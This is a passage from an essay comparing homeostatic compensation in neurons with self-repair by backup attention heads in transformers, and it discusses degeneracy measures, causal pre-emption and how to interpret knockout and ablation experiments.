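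### Different conductances from the same rule

In *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation* (2014), O’Leary, Williams and colleagues modelled the kind of mechanism that Prinz and colleagues had proposed for steering a circuit towards a target. In their model, a single calcium sensor controls the production of several types of channel. The cell adds up the difference between target and actual calcium over time, and each conductance grows in proportion to that total:

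conductance ≈ accumulated error/τ

Each channel type has its own τ. If the accumulated error is 60 in arbitrary units, a channel with a τ of 2 reaches a conductance of 30 and one with a τ of 6 reaches 10. Another cell might need an accumulated error of 90 to reach its calcium target, and would end with conductances of 45 and 15. The two cells have different conductances but the same ratio of three to one.

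The researchers ran the model 20 times from random starting points. The final conductances varied several-fold, but every cell burst in a similar pattern. Much of the variation probably came from the leak conductance, which the rule did not control and the researchers varied about a hundredfold. The starting values of the other conductances were small by comparison.

This model explains how one process can lead to many working combinations of conductances, and why conductances are correlated in living neurons. It also explains why the correlations depend on cell type, since each type could have its own set of time constants. O'Leary and colleagues produced five kinds of neuron this way, including some that burst and some that fire steadily.

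A single sensor also avoids conflicting targets. If one channel's regulator had a calcium target of 10 and another's had a target of 12, no calcium level could match both. At least one regulator would keep accumulating error, and its channel would keep changing until it reached some physical limit.

Real cells may use several kinds of feedback. Lobster neurons responded to extra Shal potassium channels even when the channels carried no current, and *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis* proposes that losing Shal also triggers a channel-specific response, separate from the regulation of activity. If other channels have similar responses, the outcome of losing a channel could differ from gene to gene.

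### When regulation preserves the rhythm

A neuron that senses only its own average activity cannot detect whether LP fires before PY. Stolting and Beer asked how a rule that relies only on this average could still restore the pyloric rhythm. They took 100 simplified pyloric circuits with realistic timing and let the rule adjust the biases of LP and PD. For each circuit, they used a search algorithm to find good targets and time constants for the rule, then tested whether the rhythm returned after they moved the two biases to various other values.

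In 71 circuits, at least one version of the rule restored the rhythm after every disturbance. In 26, the best version worked after only some disturbances, and in the other three, no version worked at all.

Success depended on whether average activity was a reliable sign of a good rhythm. Suppose that LP and PD have average outputs of 0.26 and 0.38 when the rhythm is normal. The rule will keep adjusting a faulty circuit until the rhythm returns, unless some faulty setting it can reach gives the same two averages, in which case it may stop there. Narrow targets worked best because a wide target range accepts more faulty settings.

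In one circuit, raising LP's bias lowered its average activity wherever the rhythm was normal. When LP's activity was too low, the rule raised its bias, which lowered the activity further. The rule could therefore drive this circuit out of a working rhythm. Letting the rule adjust PY as well made perfect recovery possible in 99 of the 100 circuits, including this one, although its biases then kept cycling slowly instead of settling.

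The same targets often worked for different circuits. Among the 80 circuits that a rule with an exact target could regulate reliably, about 97% of pairs shared at least one successful set of targets. In a more varied group of circuits, the figure was 69%. An animal would therefore not necessarily need a rule designed for its particular conductances.

However, Stolting and Beer disturbed only the parameters that the rule could adjust, so the original settings were always available. A cell that has permanently lost a channel can't go back to its old settings and has to find another combination that works.

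### When regulation makes a loss worse

O’Leary reviews simulations in which a model neuron loses a channel type completely. Regulation repairs some of these losses but makes others worse.

| Normal behaviour | Deleted channel | Immediate effect | After regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursting | Inward current that switches on when voltage drops | Normal bursting stops | Almost full recovery |
| Bursting | Slow calcium | Differs between two cells | Both recover |
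| Bursting | Transient calcium | Normal bursting stops | Steady firing instead of bursts |
| Steady firing | Slow calcium | Still works | Still works |
| Steady firing | Transient calcium | Still works | Stops working |

In the last case, the cell would have been better off without regulation. O'Leary explains how this can happen with an imaginary neuron that can only raise or lower two conductances together. Halving the first conductance stops the cell from working, but regulation then restores its function with new conductance values. Halving the second leaves the cell working but moves its activity away from the target. In correcting the activity, regulation pushes the conductances out of the range in which the cell works.

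An experimenter who tested the steadily firing cell right after deleting the transient calcium channel would conclude that the cell did not need it. A later test would suggest that the channel was essential. Neither test would show that the cell failed because of its own response to the deletion.

The rule may still be worth having, because cells face other changes far more often than the loss of an entire channel type. Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary (2020) found that calcium feedback can keep a model neuron working as it grows, even though the cell cannot measure its size. They also found that this compensation can fail when specific ion channels are deleted.

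According to *Channelling Evolution*, many animals that lack a channel gene have fairly normal neural activity, even though drugs that block the same channel have more severe effects. An animal without the gene can adjust throughout its development, whereas a drug acts quickly. But some drugs also affect other channels, which would exaggerate the difference.

In other cases, compensation occurs but does not help enough. Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy, can result from the loss of the sodium channel NaV1.1. In animal models, neurons make more of a related channel, NaV1.3, but the seizures continue. O'Leary suggests that the cells detect a change in excitability but fail to adjust their remaining channels correctly. There may also be no combination of the remaining channels that would work. *Genetic Convergence of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Epilepsy* adds that compensation can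 bring average activity closer to normal while disturbing its timing or its distribution across the circuit. A cell that senses only its average activity could not detect these problems.

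## Whether self-repair is degeneracy, and what a knockout can show

In 1999, Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed numerical measures of redundancy and degeneracy, based on how much the activity of a system's parts reveals about its output. These measures are extremely hard to compute for anything as large as a transformer, so they could settle only in principle whether self-repair is a form of degeneracy. They also don't take into account whether the parts have the same structure, which is half of the definition of degeneracy. Whether self-repair qualifies therefore depends mostly on what each source of recovery does.

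### Two measures based on information

Both measures use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *H* is uncertainty in bits, the mutual information of *A* and *B* is

MI(*A*; *B*) = *H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*) − *H*(*A*, *B*)

A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. Two coins that always match share 1 bit, and two unrelated coins share none.

Let *X* be a system of *n* parts, *Xⱼ* one of those parts and *O* the output. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, give the redundancy *R* as

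*R* = Σ MI(*Xⱼ*; *O*) − MI(*X*; *O*)

with the sum running over all *n* parts. *R* is high when the parts, taken one at a time, reveal more in total than the whole system does, which means that they repeat each other. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, write the degeneracy *D* as

*D* = Σ [average MI(*Xᵏ*; *O*) − (*k*/*n*) × MI(*X*; *O*)]

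Here *Xᵏ* is a subset of *k* parts, the average covers all subsets of that size, and the sum runs over every size from 1 to *n*. If the parts contributed independently, half of them would carry, on average, half the information that the whole system carries. *D* adds up the excess over that proportional share.

The table applies both formulas to systems of two parts, each of which is on half the time.

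| System | Output | MI of each part alone | MI of both | *R* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Repeats the state that both parts share | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Independent parts | Records the state of each part | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint code | Is on when exactly one part is on | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

With two parts, *D* is always half of *R*, so it adds no information. With three or more, the ratio can vary. Suppose three parts each carry the same two bits, *a* and *b*, and the output contains whatever the parts carry. Then *R* is 4 and *D* is 2. If the first part instead carries *a* and *b*, the second *b* and *c*, and the third *c* and *a*, *R* falls to 3 while *D* stays at 2. Together, the two measures can distinguish complete overlap from partial overlap.

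Biologists expect degenerate parts to overlap partially. *Networked buffering* distinguishes them from redundant parts because they respond alike under some conditions but not all. Even so, overlap is only indirect evidence about structure. *Entropy, mutual information, and systematic measures of structured spiking neural networks* (2019) describes degeneracy as high when many structurally different components can perform similar functions, but its formula has no term for structure. Two parts with completely different wiring that always carry the same bit get the same scores as exact copies, so a researcher has to establish separately that the parts differ in structure.

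### How the state of the other parts changes the score

In the table, the parts varied by themselves. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman instead inject random noise into the chosen parts, because mutual information alone does not show the direction of influence. The result then depends on what the remaining parts are doing.

Take a lamp that lights if either of two switches is on, which is the simplest case of two parts that can replace each other. If both switches vary at random, the lamp is lit in three of the four combinations, and they share 0.81 bits with it. What one switch shares with the lamp depends on the other:

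| Other switch | MI of one switch alone | *R* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays off | 1 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| Also varies | 0.31 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Stays on | 0 | −0.81 | −0.41 |

The score is positive only while the other switch is off, because flipping the first switch does nothing when the other is on. Similarly, ablating one backup head does little while the name movers work. In both cases, the remedy is to test one part after disabling the other. The joint code is just as sensitive, since *R* rises from −1 to 1 if the second part does not change.

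The lamp also illustrates two meanings of "redundancy" in information theory. Bohm, Adami and Hintze, in *What Is Redundancy?*, separate operational redundancy, which is about how different inputs predict the output, from informational redundancy, which is about whether the inputs overlap in content. They find that researchers routinely confuse the two. If either switch is on, we can predict that the lamp is lit, but we can't use the position of one switch to predict the position of the other.

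Simulations have raised further problems with *D*. Kocaoglu and Alexander tested it on random networks of ten on–off nodes and found that cutting connections increased it, the opposite of what they expected. Isolated nodes had become constant, and *D* could not distinguish a constant node from a robust one. Once every node had a small chance of flipping at random, *D* fell as they cut more connections. Some individual networks still had negative values, and Kocaoglu and Alexander do not know what these mean biologically.

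They also calculated each subset size's contribution separately. This contribution was largest when noise affected about half of the nodes and they had cut a small share of the connections. They suggest that with less damage, degenerate structures may stay hidden because the primary ones are still intact.

### What the calculation would need in a transformer

To compute *D* for GPT-2-small, a researcher would first have to choose the parts, the output and the noise. If the parts are its 144 attention heads, there are far too many subsets to test. Albert and colleagues consider the calculation impractical even for 100 parts. In Kocaoglu and Alexander's simulations of networks that size, estimates of uncertainty reached a ceiling once about 20 nodes were varying, because the simulations were too short to visit enough of the possible states.

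Sampling some of the subsets would solve only the first of these problems. A head's output is also a vector of continuous values, and when a continuous output depends exactly on a continuous input, their mutual information is usually infinite. The researcher would have to round the output or add noise to it, and the result would then depend on the amount of rounding or noise.

A smaller calculation, limited to the name movers and their backups, is feasible. A researcher could set each head to carry either the correct name or the other one, and record which name the model gives the higher probability. The lamp example is a reason to do this for the backups both with and without the name movers working.

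Another objection to *R* is that, as a single number, it does not identify the redundant parts. Albert and colleagues therefore propose a measure based on wiring alone. A connection is redundant if another path joins the same two nodes with the same overall sign, excitatory or inhibitory. The score is the share of connections that can be removed while leaving a path of the same sign between every pair of nodes that had one. They computed it for networks with thousands of nodes.

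In a transformer, this score would be high but uninformative. A 12-layer model has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers in sequence, and each of these 24 can influence every later one, which makes 276 connections. If we ignore the signs of the connections, a chain of 23 is enough for every layer to still influence every later one. The other 253 are redundant, so the score is 92%. A model with random weights would have the same score, even though it has learned nothing that could be repaired.

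### The case for calling it degeneracy

Without a usable number, degeneracy has to be judged by its verbal definition, which backup heads fit well. They have different weights from the name movers and sit at different depths, and some attend to the names in a different pattern. Several can still write the correct name, as the name movers do. They also behave differently in other contexts, since on ordinary text they sometimes move names even when every other head is working. In Chervyakov and colleagues' classification, this would be structural degeneracy, in which different groups of elements carry out one function.

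A dormant backup can still count as degenerate, because degeneracy depends on whether an element can perform a function. The codons UCC and UCU are degenerate because both encode serine, whether or not one evolved as a spare for the other. Likewise, a transformer's backups can be degenerate even if training never rewarded them for stepping in.

The backups also show a standard neuroscientific sign of degeneracy. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) uses degeneracy to explain cases where joint lesions do more harm than the sum of the separate ones. Gong and colleagues found this effect when they removed the name movers and backups together.

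However, removing two parts together can also do more damage than the separate removals predict when one part merely opposes the other. Suppose that P adds 1.0 to a logit and N responds by subtracting 0.7, so that together they supply 0.3. Removing P lowers the logit by 0.3, and removing N raises it by 0.7. These changes sum to a rise of 0.4, but removing both parts lowers the logit by 0.3, which is 0.7 below that sum, although N never does P's job. A better test is to remove the second part after the first is gone. Removing N then has no effect. The backups count as substitutes by this test, because ablating one did about twice as much damage, on average, after Gong and colleagues had removed the name movers as it did before.

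### The case against

Researchers calculate self-repair by subtracting one effect from another, so it includes anything that raises the logit after an ablation. Much of this is not a second way of doing the ablated head's job. For example, normalization can amplify the remaining signal without any component supplying what the head supplied. A later component that had been cancelling the head's output may also stop doing so, which raises the logit even though that component is doing less than before.

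These sources account for too much of the compensation to dismiss as exceptions. Removing the name movers increased the direct contribution of the other heads slightly more than that of the documented backups, and part of the other heads' increase came from suppression ending. At layer 23 of the Chinchilla model, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers suppressing less.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that ablation releases an existing coupling instead of recruiting a substitute. The same components responded when the researchers disturbed the core neurons with an unrelated, learned perturbation, and they also responded in versions of the models from before instruction training. The response therefore seems to be a property of the model rather than of one kind of ablation. But an existing coupling is compatible with degeneracy, which is itself a relation that exists before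 any damage. A response counts against degeneracy if it only removes an obstacle.

A further objection is that attention heads may not differ enough to count as degenerate. They all have the same design and differ only in their weights. If different weights count as a structural difference, almost every pair that shares a job is degenerate, and strict redundancy hardly exists in a trained model. The same problem arises for two neurons of one type with different channels. The problem goes away if degeneracy requires the parts to behave differently in some other context, as at least some backup heads do.

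Degeneracy seems to be one cause of self-repair, and its share varies. It is large for indirect object identification, where the backups' response prevented about two thirds of the loss, and apparently small at layer 23. Degeneracy can also exist without self-repair. If two heads each add 3 to the correct name's margin, and removing one doesn't change the output of any other component, the model still answers correctly with either head alone, even though there is no self-repair.

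### Which part caused the answer

The name movers may count as a cause of the answer even if a backup would have produced it without them. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In the standard example, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) repeats, Jim is both stabbed and poisoned. If the knife kills him before the poison acts, the stabbing caused his death, although he would have died without it. In overdetermination, both causes operate at once, as when two rocks hit a bottle together and either alone would have broken it.

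A single ablation is a but-for test, which checks whether an outcome would have occurred without the supposed cause. This test fails in cases of both pre-emption and overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption and concludes that ablation studies probably miss many more components than researchers expect. It considers pre-emption the easier case because a researcher can ablate the known components and see what takes over. With overdetermination, nothing indicates where to look, and finding the components may require searching over whole sets of them.

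The boundary between preemption and overdetermination is not settled. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) uses "overdetermination" for any case where a theory recognizes a cause that fails the but-for test, which would include a fully backed-up name mover.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates, and they suggest looking for the answer in Joseph Halpern's work. Halpern's modified definition of an actual cause corrects the but-for test by allowing some other variables, called the witness, to be held at their actual values. If changing the supposed cause then changes the outcome, it counts as a cause, provided that no smaller set of changes would also change the outcome.

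When the backup is dormant, the witness is its silence. If the answer fails when the primary head is removed and the backup is held silent, the primary head was the cause. Researchers already run this experiment in transformers, because they freeze later components whenever they measure a direct effect. When two parts are active and either suffices, removing one while holding the other at its real value doesn't change the outcome, so the cause is the pair rather than either part alone.

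The definition is harder to apply to the actual results, because it gives a yes-or-no answer about an outcome, while the margin varies by degree. With the eight backups frozen, removing the name movers lowered the margin by about 0.85, from 2.57 to 1.72, so the model would usually still have preferred the correct name. Freezing the rest of the network as well would subtract the name movers' full direct contribution of 2.52, leaving a margin of only about 0.05. Whether the name movers "caused" the preference therefore depends on how much of the network the researcher holds fixed and how large a margin counts as a preference.

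The definition can also count a component as a cause when its signal is erased before reaching the output. Suppose an early component writes *u* and a later one subtracts *u*, so the output is zero. If we hold the later component's contribution at −*u* and remove the early one, the output becomes −*u*, so the early component qualifies as a cause of the zero. Halpern's test explains why a part with a small total effect may not be idle, but a researcher still needs graded interventions to tell a cancelled part from a replaced one.

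### Fixed functions and changing parameters

Knockouts rely on John Stuart Mill's method of difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* explains that this method compares a situation in which something occurs with one in which it does not. If the two differ in only one other factor, that factor is causally relevant. Ablation in a transformer meets this condition almost perfectly. The researcher replaces one component's output without changing how any other component computes its output from its input, so later heads behave differently only because they receive different inputs.

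Philosophers who define causes through interventions call a system modular if a researcher can change one of its mechanisms without changing the rules by which the others work. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward emphasizes the role of modularity in explaining how a mechanism works, but finds plausible John Dupré's view that many biological systems do not fit this kind of explanation well. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell has argued that gene knockouts can violate modularity because the rest of the system may reorganize after the loss.

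A simple formula shows what reorganization does to a measurement. Let *F*(1, θ) be a system's performance with a part present and *F*(0, θ) its performance without it, where θ stands for all the other parameters. If those parameters have changed to θ′ by the time of the test, the measured loss is

*F*(1, θ) − *F*(0, θ′) = [*F*(1, θ) − *F*(0, θ)] − [*F*(0, θ′) − *F*(0, θ)]

Suppose that removing a part lowers performance from 10 to 4, and performance then recovers to 8 over a week. The loss measured at the end of the week is 2, which is the immediate loss of 6 minus a later adjustment of 4. In an ablated transformer the parameters θ never change, so the later adjustment is zero and any self-repair is already included in the immediate loss. A lobster ganglion has weaker synapses and different currents several days after a nerve cut, so its later adjustment can be large.

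Putting the part back would distinguish the two kinds of recovery. When the researcher stops the ablation, the transformer returns to its original output of exactly 10. The animal would still have the parameters it changed to compensate for the missing part, so it might overshoot or lose its rhythm.

One reply to Mitchell is that modularity survives if the description includes the process that reorganizes the system. In Stolting and Beer's homeostatic rule, a neuron's bias changes in proportion to an error in its activity. After a loss, the bias changes under the same rule. If the bias counts as a variable rather than a fixed setting, modularity holds, and the real complication is a feedback loop. The reply seems right in principle but helps experimenters only a little, because biologists seldom know the rule a living cell follows.

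How quickly a system recovers matters more here than whether it is alive. A neuron can compensate quickly for a blocked channel without making new ones. The same is true of a crab's circuit in its first minutes of warming, and probably of the mouse premotor cortex, where a silenced hemisphere recovers its plan before the animal moves. In these cases the parameters have had little time to change, and recovery comes from components responding to new inputs, as in a transformer. Neural circuits, however, have loops, so a briefly silenced part can regain its own state.

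Differences between individuals are a separate complication, which Bernard expresses by replacing *y* = *f*(*x*) with *y* = *fᵢ*(*x*), where each animal *i* has its own function. In transformers, *f* is the same for every copy of GPT-2-small but differs between models trained from different random seeds. Slow compensation changes *fᵢ* within a single animal.

Bernard also warns that a difference between groups may be unrelated to the function being studied. If all the brain settings that support normal vision lay on the surface of a sphere, with healthy people near one pole and people with epilepsy near the other, the groups' averages would differ greatly, but the difference would have nothing to do with sight. Likewise, a conductance that has changed after an injury may have caused the recovery, resulted from it or made no difference.

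### What follows from each result

Hu and colleagues explicitly compare lesions with ablations. Either can show that a part is causally relevant, but does not establish what the part does. They recommend stating what operation the part supposedly performs, then predicting where and when the effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should not. They also warn that every such inference depends on the choice of measurement. Their principles are general, so interpreting a particular result still requires considering the known ways in which knockouts mislead.

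| Effect of removing one part | Possible explanations in both systems | Additional explanations in animals |
|---|---|---|
| None | The part is irrelevant, has a substitute, was being cancelled, or affects something the test did not measure | The system had time to adjust, or the effects in different animals cancelled out |
| Partial | The part contributes a little, or contributes a lot and the system compensates | Some animals lose everything and others nothing |
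| Large | The function depends on the part, or the intervention disrupted parts that do the work | The animal's own later adjustment caused the failure |

If ablating a head has no effect, researchers can measure its direct effect with all later components frozen. A clear direct effect shows that the head is not irrelevant, so the null result must come from compensation or cancellation. Ablating the head at several strengths can help to distinguish the two. If the direct effect is also zero, the head may still be a dormant backup, so researchers have to remove the likely primary heads and test it again. No finite number of such tests proves a head irrelevant in every context. McGrath and colleagues suspect that models are more likely to withstand the ablation of more important components.

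In an animal, finding no effect is most informative when the experimenter has tested both soon after the loss and later. An immediate failure followed by recovery suggests either adjustment or a temporary disturbance elsewhere. If there is no failure at either time, slow adjustment is an unlikely explanation, but another part may have substituted quickly. Bernard notes that systematic gene deletions often have subtle effects, but that some parts remain indispensable because no other configuration can make up for them. Degeneracy therefore does not justify assuming that a part matters when removing it has no visible effect.

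When a knockout has a partial effect, the size of that effect is a poor measure of how much the part contributes, so researchers studying a transformer should also report the direct effect. The recovery may also be narrower than it looks, because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, restoring a logit does not show whether later components have replaced the other features that the ablated layer supplied. In animal studies, researchers should present the individual results before the average.

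A large effect from knocking out a part rules out complete compensation under the conditions of the test, but it does not show that the part performs the function. In a transformer, the first check is to repeat the ablation with a less disruptive replacement value, since zeros can make later components behave abnormally. The second is to test whether unrelated abilities survive. In an animal, the check is to record from the regions the part sends signals to and look for the kind of disruption that silencing Nif caused in songbirds.

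Even a well-controlled result describes only the system tested. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across conditions and implementations, and cite studies in which a model's algorithm stayed fairly stable through training while the heads that carried it out changed. If knocking out one head has a large effect, that is therefore better evidence that the model performs a certain step than that another model would use the corresponding head.

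The order of these checks hardly matters in a transformer, where, as McGrath and colleagues stress, researchers can repeat their interventions at will, but it matters a great deal in an animal. There, researchers have to measure the intact circuit first, then use reversible silencing, and only then make a permanent lesion, because the original system will not be available again.
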